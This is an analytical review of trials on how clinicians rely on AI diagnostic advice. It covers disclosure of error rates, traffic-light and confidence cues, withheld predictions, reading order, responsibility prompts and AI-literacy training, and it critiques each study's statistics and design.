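Neither an AUC nor sensitivity shows how often a "normal" or an "abnormal" result is wrong. In this experiment, 4 of the AI's 41 "normal" results were wrong (a false omission rate of 10%), as were 8 of its 49 "abnormal" ones (a false discovery rate of 16%). A radiologist who knew that one "normal" result in ten was a missed cancer would have had good reason to search those X-rays carefully.

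Bernstein's group later tested disclosing these two rates to mock jurors rather than radiologists. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the case, in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. When the AI had missed it too, 50% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 34% of those told that the AI's false omission rate was 1%. When the AI had flagged the bleed, disclosing its false discovery rate reduced the share from 72.9% to 48.8%. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein suggests that without this information people have "magical thinking about AI". The experiment shows that disclosing error rates can change how lay people judge a radiologist, but it did not test whether radiologists who know the rates make better diagnoses.

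People can also make too little use of a model when they know how accurate it is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a preprint about people who were not clinicians, participants knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers. They would have done far better by copying the AI if it performed as it had before. Each extra point of confidence in their own first answer went with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting answer. Here too, every participant received the accuracy figure, so the effect of disclosing it is unknown.

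### Benchmark accuracy with a traffic light

Qazi and colleagues began a trial of disclosure in Pakistan in January 2026. Seventy-two physicians with training in LLMs diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes. They randomised physicians to see the recommendations alone or with two cues.

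The cues appeared when a physician opened a recommendation. At the top was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. Below it was a rating of this particular recommendation, as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average from three LLMs of different families. The trial's registry record, republished by Syfrah (2026), gives the rule for the colours:

- Red: the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
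- Orange: the average is at or above the benchmark but below 100%.
- Green: the average is 100%.

For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 90% and the three LLMs gave ratings of 95%, 80% and 50%, the average would be 75% and the light would be red.

Physicians who saw both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The most accurate final diagnosis earned 18 points and each correct finding earned one, so the score depended much more on the final diagnosis than it had in the 2023 trial of GPT-4. The gain is therefore less likely to have come only from longer lists of findings. The interval is wide, though, and a 2-point gain would matter much less to a hospital than a 13-point gain.

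This result does not show that disclosing a model's accuracy works, because no group saw the accuracy figure without the traffic light. The figure couldn't help a physician find the three vignettes with errors, and it probably overstated how reliable the altered advice was. The traffic light probably produced most of the benefit, and may also have offset some harm from the accuracy figure.

The traffic light was based on three other LLMs' assessments of ChatGPT's recommendation, so a red light gave the physician a second opinion on the case as well as information about ChatGPT. A hospital could get such a second opinion by running another LLM, without disclosing anything about the first.

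The second opinion may also have been unusually good in this trial. Researchers chose the errors, which were not necessarily mistakes that LLMs tend to make, so other LLMs may have spotted them easily. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and produce a green light.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six vignettes. If the cues helped only with the three flawed recommendations, the gain on those was about 15 points. But orange and green lights could also have encouraged physicians to accept correct advice they would otherwise have ignored. Separate results for flawed and unaltered recommendations would show how much of the gain came from reducing over-reliance.

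A factorial trial could separate the effects of the two cues by assigning physicians to see the accuracy figure, the traffic light, both or neither. With the same 72 physicians, it could estimate each cue's average effect about as precisely as this trial estimated their joint effect, because every physician would contribute to both comparisons.

### Confidence scores

The confidence figures in the ChestAId experiment were random, so clinicians could not have gained from them. Few trials have tested confidence figures from a real model, and those trials were small.

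The preprint *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports a study of 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, who classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians read ten images without AI, then ten in each of four stages that gave them progressively more information. They first saw the AI's diagnosis, then also its probability for each possible answer, then also marks on the image.

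The researchers called the AI's confidence low if its highest probability was under 90%. When shown the probabilities, clinicians agreed less with low-confidence suggestions (by 0.19 on a five-point scale) and took longer over them than in the stage without probabilities. High confidence did not significantly change agreement or trust. Low scores therefore seemed to affect clinicians more than high ones, although the order of the stages was fixed and the researchers did not randomise confidence. Images on which the AI had low confidence were probably harder for clinicians too, so they might have hesitated whatever score they saw.

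The abstract also claims that high confidence led to over-reliance and made diagnoses less accurate, but this probably rests on a misprint. In the results, accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence, reported as significant (p = 0.020), and by 8.7 points with low confidence, reported as not significant (p = 0.675). Those figures imply standard errors of about 0.6 and 21 points, yet the standard errors for trust in the same two groups are nearly equal. If the two p-values were printed the wrong way round, both standard errors for accuracy would be just under 4 points. The significant fall would then be the one with low confidence, as one would expect if the AI was less sure about harder images, and there would be no evidence that high confidence did harm.

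A confidence score can be wrong. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), a preprint, describes a test in which five medical experts saw a model's classifications of blood cells, each with an uncertainty score. Some wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, which gave the experts a reason to believe them. The preprint concludes that such scores are not enough to prevent overconfidence in a model, which is plausible, but five people are too few to establish it.

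A clinician has to combine even an accurate probability with her own judgement, and radiologists seem to do this badly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. They attribute this to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and wrongly treating them as independent of what the radiologists already knew.

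The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, is easy to make. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, then sees haze on the X-ray and raises this to 50%. The haze has multiplied the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. The AI then reports pneumonia because of the same haze. If she treats its report as new evidence of equal strength, she will multiply the odds by four again and reach 80%, although she has learned nothing more about the patient. Telling her which data the model used might prevent this, since she could see that she already had all the same information.

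### When the model withholds its prediction

A system can hide a doubtful prediction and leave the decision to the clinician, instead of showing the prediction with a low confidence score. Researchers call this selective prediction. They have usually evaluated it by simulation, assuming that clinicians who see no prediction will decide as they would without AI.

In the preprint *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. As in the group's heat-map trial, the patients had acute respiratory failure, and the AI scored pneumonia, heart failure and COPD separately. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score, right or wrong, and the other 134 to see the message "the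 model defers to you" in place of wrong scores.

Because a real system would sometimes hide a correct score, about 11% of the scores the researchers hid were correct. Clinicians in this group also had to confirm, before they could continue, that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it deferred.

The results below cover only the conditions for which the researchers had marked the AI's score for hiding, nearly all of them wrong.

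| | No AI | Score shown | Score hidden, with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Had the condition but not treated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the scores removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians missed treatments about as often when they read that the model had deferred as when they saw its mostly wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues cite evidence that missed treatment may do more harm than unnecessary treatment in these patients.

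Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found nothing, despite the check on their understanding. If that were the only reason, they should also have given less unnecessary treatment than clinicians without AI, but they did not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may also have concentrated on the conditions whose scores they could still see. Pneumonia is easier to overlook when the screen shows a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia.

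The rise in missed treatments was significant compared with no AI. The 5-point advantage of hiding scores over showing them is less certain, because the published tests compare each AI group only with the vignettes without AI. Those vignettes also always came first. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. A hospital would have to predict which scores were wrong, so it would still show some of them.

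Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used decision-support software in their practice and by 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference, and those who had used the software were also older and more likely to be physicians, so familiarity with it may not be the reason.

The trial also can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of hiding the score. Adding a group that sees the wrong score with a warning that it is unreliable could test disclosure itself. This might also reduce missed treatments if clinicians had been treating a missing score as a "no".

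### Learning a model's accuracy from experience

Disclosure matters partly because clinicians cannot always work out a model's accuracy by using it. In the two 2026 experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians failed to notice that an AI's labels were worthless, even though they saw what happened to each patient.

In the first experiment, the imaginary drug worked equally well whichever label the AI had given a patient. The 105 physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, when the correct answer for both groups was 50.

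In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when both ratings should have been zero.

Physicians' trust in the labels added to the difficulty by limiting what they could learn. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw what happened without the drug in only about three. They treated about 17 of the others. Among treated patients, chance alone would often make the two groups' recovery rates differ by 15 percentage points or more, so someone who initially believed the labels could reasonably have kept some of that belief.

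The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because they had good evidence that patients did not need the drug. They left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered without the drug, yet physicians rated it as moderately effective.

Vinas and colleagues think physicians would probably have paid more attention to the outcomes if they had known that the AI was experimental, but their experiments did not test this.

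*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, cites a study in which wrong advice lowered users' trust in the AI. In a clinic, however, noticing errors takes time. A clinician needs about 85 patients with confirmed diagnoses to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time. Kuang and colleagues interviewed a doctor in Singapore who estimated that he ordered two chest X-rays a day, so he would need more than two months of working days to reach that number.

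Clinicians may also use a poor test of accuracy. Some of the Singapore doctors gained confidence when the AI agreed with their own reading, but the two can agree when both are wrong. Some compared the AI with the radiologist's later report, which is a better check.

### What nobody seems to have tested

There appear to be no randomised trials that give some clinicians one of the following facts, give others the same advice without it, and compare their diagnoses when the advice is wrong:

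- the model's overall accuracy, with no other cue
- its false omission or false discovery rate
- the population whose data trained it
- whether anyone has validated it
- a named fault.

The most surprising gap in the research is the lack of tests of telling clinicians about a model's specific faults, since clinicians could then know exactly which advice to doubt. In the 2023 heat-map trial, clinicians had to infer the fault from highlighted bones or body fat. The researchers could instead have told them, "This model gives high pneumonia scores to all patients aged 80 or over." A trial of that size could probably have shown whether this sentence prevented most of the 11.3-point drop in diagnostic accuracy caused by the biased models.

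Disclosing a model's training data would be less useful. A clinician who learns that 84% of the training patients were white has a reason to be careful with the model's results for other patients, but she can't tell which way to adjust because she doesn't know whether the model finds too much disease in them or too little.

A trial that tells clinicians about a specific fault should also include younger patients, whose scores the fault doesn't affect, and patients over 80 who have pneumonia. A clinician who overcorrects for the fault could leave those older patients without antibiotics.

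## Changing reliance through reading order, responsibility and training

Hospitals can also try to change how clinicians use AI advice without revealing anything about the model. They can ask clinicians to judge each case before seeing the advice, tell them who is responsible for the diagnosis, or train them to use AI. Changing the order has made little clear difference so far. Prompts about responsibility improved accuracy in one small trial, but they may have come with information about the AI's confidence. No randomised trial seems to have tested whether AI-literacy training makes clinicians less likely to follow wrong advice.

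### Why judging first might help, or not

In the earlier example, a clinician is right in 70% of cases and an AI in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If there are only two possible diagnoses and she judges first, she and the AI will agree in 62 of 100 cases and be right in 56 of those (90%). In the 38 cases where they disagree, the AI will be right in 24 (63%). Comparing the two answers helps her decide which advice to examine more closely, much as a confidence flag would, although she has learned nothing about the model.

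If a clinician sees the AI's diagnosis before making her own, she may share more of its mistakes, which would make her agreement weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right.

A clinician who judges a case before seeing the AI's advice may become attached to her answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, cite psychological research in which people found it hard to reverse decisions, partly because they looked for supporting evidence. Reopening a finished analysis also takes effort. If the clinician never changes her first answer, she gains nothing from the AI's 24 corrections.

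Fogliato and colleagues compared the two reading orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw a real model's predictions alongside each X-ray, while the other eight recorded provisional answers first. The second group changed only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's.

Having radiologists make their own judgement before seeing the AI's predictions reduced their agreement with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On findings where the researchers expected experts to agree most, radiologists who judged first were 94% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 96% for those who saw its predictions at once. When the AI was wrong, the two groups were 66% and 62% accurate, respectively. If these differences are accurate, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the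 time (2 ÷ (2 + 4)). But the standard errors of the differences are about 1.4 and 4.5 points, so neither difference is well established.

Radiologists who saw the predictions immediately were also more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They may have taken the disagreement more seriously because they had not yet committed to an answer.

### AI as first or second opinion

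Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested reading order with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They used the same vignettes as Goh and colleagues, a similar rubric, and a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to work as a collaborator.

In the AI-first arm, 27 physicians pasted each vignette into GPT-4 and read its suggested diagnoses and next steps before writing their own answers. In the AI-second arm, 43 physicians first answered using their usual sources. They then pasted the vignette and their answers into GPT-4, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers.

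GPT-4 also synthesised the two opinions. It listed each possible diagnosis, showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it, and gave the evidence for and against it. Physicians could then question GPT-4 about any of this.

| Condition | Average score | Difference from usual sources (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual sources | 75% | – |
| AI second | 82% | +6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
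| AI first | 85% | +9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the abstract) | Not given |

The 75% is the average of the first answers in the AI-second arm, not the score of a separate control group, so that arm's gain includes any benefit of a second look at the case. The AI-first gain doesn't include this benefit, because it is a comparison between different physicians.

Scores were 3.0 points higher with the AI first, but the interval ran from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one that still mattered. In Xu and colleagues' skin-disease experiments, final accuracy was also much the same in either order.

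The order may matter more for some decisions than others. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first arm scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This was a secondary outcome, analysed with a t-test that ignored clustering by physician, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

The arms differed in more than order, because physicians in the AI-second arm saw the synthesis automatically, while those in the AI-first arm could choose whether to see it.

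Neither arm clearly differed from GPT-4 alone. That comparison used only 30 of GPT-4's answers, so it doesn't establish that physicians using AI did as well as GPT-4 alone, and there is no sign that they did better.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement over the earlier GPT-4 trial, in which access to the ordinary chatbot raised scores by only 2 points. This is plausible, but the new trial had no group using the ordinary chatbot for comparison. Its physicians also had more experience with generative AI; 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

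### When the second opinion copies the first

The AI's second opinion was not fully independent. The researchers told GPT-4 to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but its input already included those answers. In a sample of 29 cases from each arm, GPT-4 listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases. When it had not seen a physician's answers, it listed all three of the comparison diagnoses in 3% of cases.

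This copying weakens the main argument for judging first, because an AI that repeats a physician's wrong diagnosis seems to confirm it.

In the preprint *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in simulations using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight LLMs. Adding a clinician's list that left out the correct diagnosis made the LLMs 5.4 percentage points less likely, on average, to include it in their own lists. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o but close to zero for some newer models. Adding a list that contained the correct diagnosis made the LLMs 20.4 points more likely to include it, partly because they could repeat it from the clinician's list.

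Software could avoid the problem by running the LLM on the vignette alone and hiding its answer until the clinician has recorded hers. The two opinions would then be independent, and the LLM could still compare them afterwards. The AI-second arm did not test this arrangement, so its results may understate the benefit of having clinicians judge first.

### Whether the trial could detect over-reliance

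The trial by Everett and colleagues could not measure over-reliance well. The researchers planted no errors in GPT-4's advice and did not report separately what physicians did when it was right and when it was wrong. In the AI-first arm, physicians gave no answer before seeing the advice, so nobody can tell which wrong answers came from the AI.

The AI-second arm provides some evidence of harm. After physicians consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%). Some of those 12 physicians may have followed bad advice, but others may have changed their minds for another reason. The researchers saved the transcripts, so graders could mark GPT-4's advice in each case and calculate how often physicians gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong one, though there would be few such cases with a model this accurate.

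### Who is responsible for the diagnosis

A clinician who thinks she shares responsibility with an AI may check its advice less carefully. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether different statements about responsibility change diagnoses.

The analysis included 96 Chinese physicians, 24 in each of four arms. Each physician diagnosed ten vignettes adapted from licensing-exam questions, then saw advice and a rationale from GPT-5.2 and could revise any diagnosis that differed from the AI's.

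| Arm | Message about responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | The physician alone is responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | The physician and the AI share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | When the two disagree, a prompt asks the physician to check the case and take responsibility for the decision | 71.7% | 0.040 |

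Accuracy was 12.5 percentage points higher in the dynamic arm than in the control arm (95% interval 4.3 to 20.7). Both arms had the AI, so the difference is the effect of the added prompts. Equal responsibility was associated with accuracy 9.6 points lower, though the interval just includes no effect (19.9 points lower to 0.7 higher).

Telling physicians that they were solely responsible changed little. Physicians in the control arm may already have assumed this, as is normal in medicine. The statement also could not create real liability, because the experiment was online and involved no patients.

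### What the calibration result means

Liu and Wu measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. They converted each confidence rating from a 1–7 scale to a number between 0 and 1, and scored a right diagnosis as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The absolute difference between the converted rating and the diagnosis score is the calibration measure, so a lower value means better calibration. A rating of 6 becomes 0.83, which gives a difference of 0.17 if the diagnosis is right and 0.83 if it is wrong.

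The average gap was 0.150 in the control arm and 0.040 in the dynamic arm. If the researchers averaged the gaps case by case, physicians in the dynamic arm must have given almost all their right answers the highest possible confidence and almost all their wrong answers the lowest. That is hard to believe, because few people would submit a diagnosis they had no confidence in.

The researchers more likely compared each physician's average confidence with her share of correct answers. A physician who is right in seven of ten cases and always reports about 70% confidence would then have a gap near zero, even though her confidence doesn't indicate which three answers are wrong. The result would mean that physicians in the dynamic arm judged their overall performance well, which is useful but doesn't show that they could recognise their mistakes.

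### Why the responsibility trial is hard to interpret

The dynamic arm may have combined responsibility with disclosure. The protocol for *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, filed after the trial ended, states that physicians in this arm also saw the AI's confidence level. The published paper describes responsibility as the only difference between the arms. If the protocol is right, the confidence level could have produced some or all of the gain.

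Liu and Wu suggest that the prompts encouraged more careful checking. The prompts may instead have made physicians switch to the AI's answer more often, which would raise accuracy if the AI was usually right. Physicians changed more diagnoses in the dynamic arm than in the control arm, but they also changed more in the equal arm, where accuracy was lower. The paper doesn't report GPT-5.2's accuracy on the ten vignettes or separate right advice from wrong, so readers can't tell whether either group relied on the model more appropriately.

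Physicians also worked quickly. The whole session took about ten minutes, according to the ISRCTN registry entry *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), which leaves less than a minute per vignette to make a diagnosis, read the advice and reconsider. A prompt to slow down might help less in a clinic where physicians already take longer, or where they have seen the same prompt hundreds of times.

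The paper reports that 105 physicians were assigned by simple randomisation and that nine were excluded for failing attention checks, which left exactly 24 in every arm. If each of the remaining 96 had an equal chance of being in any arm, a split this even would happen in only about one in 900 trials. The platform may have filled each arm to a quota, but the paper doesn't describe this.

The closest comparison with disclosure is the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which an accuracy figure and a traffic light raised scores by 7.6 points (1.4 to 13.9). That trial and Liu and Wu's responsibility trial both added cues to an LLM's advice on written cases. But Qazi and colleagues scored diagnostic reasoning and planted errors in half the recommendations, whereas Liu and Wu counted correct diagnoses and report no planted errors. Given these differences and the heavy overlap between the intervals,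 the larger gain in Liu and Wu's trial is not a reason to prefer its prompts.

### Does AI-literacy training reduce over-reliance?

Planted errors misled physicians in the Pakistani trial even though every participant had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs. The preprint *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites this result as evidence that training "did not eliminate automation bias". That is true in the loose sense of automation bias, but the result doesn't show that training had no effect.

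The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the harm from flawed advice. Trained physicians lost 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 28, training halved the harm. If they would also have lost 14, training made no difference. If they would have lost only 10, training increased the harm, perhaps by making physicians too confident that they could spot errors.

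The same team's other trials have the same limitation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a preprint, describes a trial that trained 60 physicians and then randomised them to work with or without an LLM. Because both groups were trained, the trial measures the effect of the LLM but not of the training. Comparing the result with that of the 2023 GPT-4 trial, whose physicians had no such course, would not isolate the effect of training, because the trials also differed in country, physicians and model version.

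The preprint *Tool or Tutor?* (He, Li and Puranam, 2025) varied whether 336 medical students had AI while learning to diagnose lung cancer, while making diagnoses, or both. AI improved performance in each role, but it taught the students about cancer rather than the weaknesses of AI. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* used a before-and-after design, so any improvement could be partly due to practice.

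The closest randomised test is *The Impact of Training Dental Students to Use an Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform*, a small proof-of-concept trial in dentistry. The platform predicts whether removing deep decay will expose the soft tissue inside a tooth. In an earlier study that the trial report cites, participants' F1 score rose only from 0.59 to 0.61 when they used such a model, although the model alone scored 0.71. They would have scored higher by copying the model, so training might sometimes need to increase reliance.

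To test AI-literacy training directly, researchers would randomise physicians to take the course before or after the trial, and then randomise each group to receive flawed or unaltered advice. They would measure the effect of training on over-reliance by comparing how much flawed advice lowered performance in the two groups. Judging by the precision of the Pakistani trial, which had 44 physicians, they would need about 240 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference. They would also need to check that the course didn't make physicians reject more correct advice.
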